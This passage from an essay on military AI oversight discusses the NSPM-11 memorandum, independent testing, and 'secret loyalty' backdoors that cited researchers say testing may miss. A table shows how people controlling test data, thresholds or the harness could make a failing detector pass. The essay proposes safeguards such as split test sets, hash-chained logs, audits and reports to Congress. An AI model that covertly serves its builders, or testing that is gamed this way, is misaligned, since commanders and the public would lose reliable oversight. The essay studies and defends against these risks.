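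Companies are another group that can refuse. The NSPM-11 memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describe this as a requirement to drop firms that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, which observers largely consider a response to the Pentagon's legal dispute with Anthropic. The government's case has merit, because voters did not choose the company and troops cannot depend on a supplier who might withdraw a tool during a battle. But the requirement also takes the power to refuse away from one more party outside the chain of command.

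Nguyen and Horowitz point out that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. It defines that chain as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's language on constitutional rights "lip service". That judgement, from a privacy advocacy group, may be too harsh, since commanders do face discipline and prosecution. But a chain of command deals best with misconduct below the person at the top, so somebody outside has to know if that person gives an unlawful order.

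Independent testers matter most here, even without a veto. DOT&E reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary, so its findings reach people whom the Secretary cannot dismiss. The 2025 cut shows that this protection works slowly, since the office still had only about half its former civilian staff in January 2026.

People can also describe what happened when no official record reaches the public. Outsiders know about the reported sample check on Lavender because intelligence officers described it to journalists. If software had drawn the sample, marked it and approved the list, fewer people would have been able to describe the process. The officers' accounts appeared about six months into the war, too late to affect the original approval.

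### A commander's need for assurance

Commanders worry that a model might serve someone else. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. Davidson and colleagues describe a more hidden danger they call secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users while advancing its builders' interests. They name foreign adversaries and government officials as possible culprits but consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A commenter on their summary was equally afraid of hackers who secretly alter the training code.

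Davidson and colleagues expect careful testing before any military use, but doubt that it would be enough if the developer were far ahead of the organisations that oversee it. In their fictional example, set in 2030 and after, outside bodies test a government project's systems rigorously and find nothing, because the project has moved too far ahead of them. Their evidence from existing systems consists of laboratory demonstrations. A vehicle detector also has no agenda to hide, so the commander has the narrower question of whether somebody deliberately made it wrong about certain cases.

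Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing a model's outputs may not reveal behaviour that somebody planted during training. A larger test set may not solve this problem, because regression tests and held-out data both rely on outputs. After every retraining, the commander therefore also needs evidence about how developers made the model, including who chose the data, who could change the training software and who handled the weights afterwards.

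The commander and the public therefore need much the same testers, people outside the developer's control who can inspect the training as well as the resulting model. They may disagree about whom those testers should answer to. Davidson and colleagues argue that even powerful leaders should favour strong protections when they cannot be sure who will hold the advantage later. A defence secretary who weakens independent testing leaves a weaker testing office to a successor and has less protection against a dishonest supplier in the meantime.

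### Who controls the test data, the thresholds and the harness

Automated testing does not remove the need to trust people. It moves much of that trust from the person who signs for each version to those who control the test. The invented vehicle detector failed its pass rule on two of four conditions, trucks under trees and ambulances. Three kinds of control could change that outcome with no change to the detector:

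| What a person controls | Decision | Effect on the invented update |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Leave out the 40 ambulance images and the condition that uses them | The ambulance failure disappears |
| Thresholds | Accept a loss of 6 points in a slice instead of 3 | The trucks pass, since the lower bound is −5.7 points |
| Test harness | Choose which version runs and which results the software records | The official sees a pass without knowing what the software tested |

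The first two decisions together would release the detector. Either might be legitimate, since a tester could have found that the ambulance pictures were mislabeled, and a commander facing a new camouflage could reasonably accept a larger loss on trucks. But a changed number in a settings file attracts less attention than an officer who refuses to sign. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that shifting risk thresholds, deliberately or inadvertently, weakens long-established safety-engineering principles under which many AI systems would be too unsafe for military use.

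Whoever can alter the images, the margins or the harness therefore has much of the power once held by the official who signed. They should sign for their changes and give a reason, as that official did. Ideally, no single person could change all three.

### Safeguards and what they depend on

The test agencies already withhold the independent dataset from developers, but this protects less well against pressure from the top of the department, because the agencies belong to it. A second office outside the department could hold some of the test images.

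Suppose testers divide 3,000 ambulance images at random between two offices. If neither half produces an error, the combined result supports the same limit on the error rate as before, about 1 in 1,000. If the first office reports no errors and the second reports eight, the chance that the random split put all eight in the second half is 0.5^8, or 1 in 256. Someone should then inspect the first office's images and software. The drawback is that each extra office holding the images gives an opponent another place to steal them from.

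A digital signature ties a log entry to the holder of a particular key. If each entry also contains a short code computed from the previous entry, anyone who alters an old entry breaks the match with all the later ones. An inspector can then see which version of the model passed, on which images and under which margins, and who changed the margins. The person who keeps the log could still rebuild the whole chain, so someone else needs a copy of the latest code. A signed log can accurately record a bad test, and it helps only if someone reads it.

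Outside auditors can rerun old tests instead of relying on summaries. If officials had misreported three of a year's 52 weekly releases, an auditor who reran 20 at random would have a 78% chance of picking at least one. With ten reruns, the chance is 48%. The pipeline would have to keep every released version with its test images, and the auditors would need clearances and the skill to understand the results. Davidson and colleagues' doubt about overseers who fall behind the developer applies to auditors too.

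Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* discusses inspection between countries, where the parties trust each other least. It calls for an agreement on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, with privacy protections so that nobody has to hand over everything. It predicts that agreement will be hard to reach, noting that the Biological Weapons Convention has gone decades without a working verification regime. A legislature has an easier task with its own armed forces because it can make access to these materials a condition of funding.

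Duties to report to a legislature are the safeguards a defence secretary can least easily cancel, because they are set in law. But the existing duties, to notify Congress of waived senior reviews and to report yearly on approvals, do not clearly cover a retrained model that officials judge to be within an earlier approval. Most updates would be of this kind.

By contrast, some of the reports that the White House memorandum requires can stay inside the executive branch. An agency may grant itself an exception of up to a year, including for testing, to keep using a company it would otherwise have to drop. The agency's head must report the exception in writing within 30 days to two of the President's assistants, but the memorandum does not require a copy for Congress.

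A useful annual report on retrained models would need to include little secret information. It could state how many versions each programme released, how many versions failed a test, how many failed versions officials released anyway, and how often someone loosened a margin or removed test images. The armed services committees could see the details in a classified annex. Members may still ignore the report, particularly when their own party runs the department, and a yearly count arrives long after a dangerous version has reached the field. So Congress could ask for notice within days whenever an official releases a version that failed its test on protected people or vehicles.
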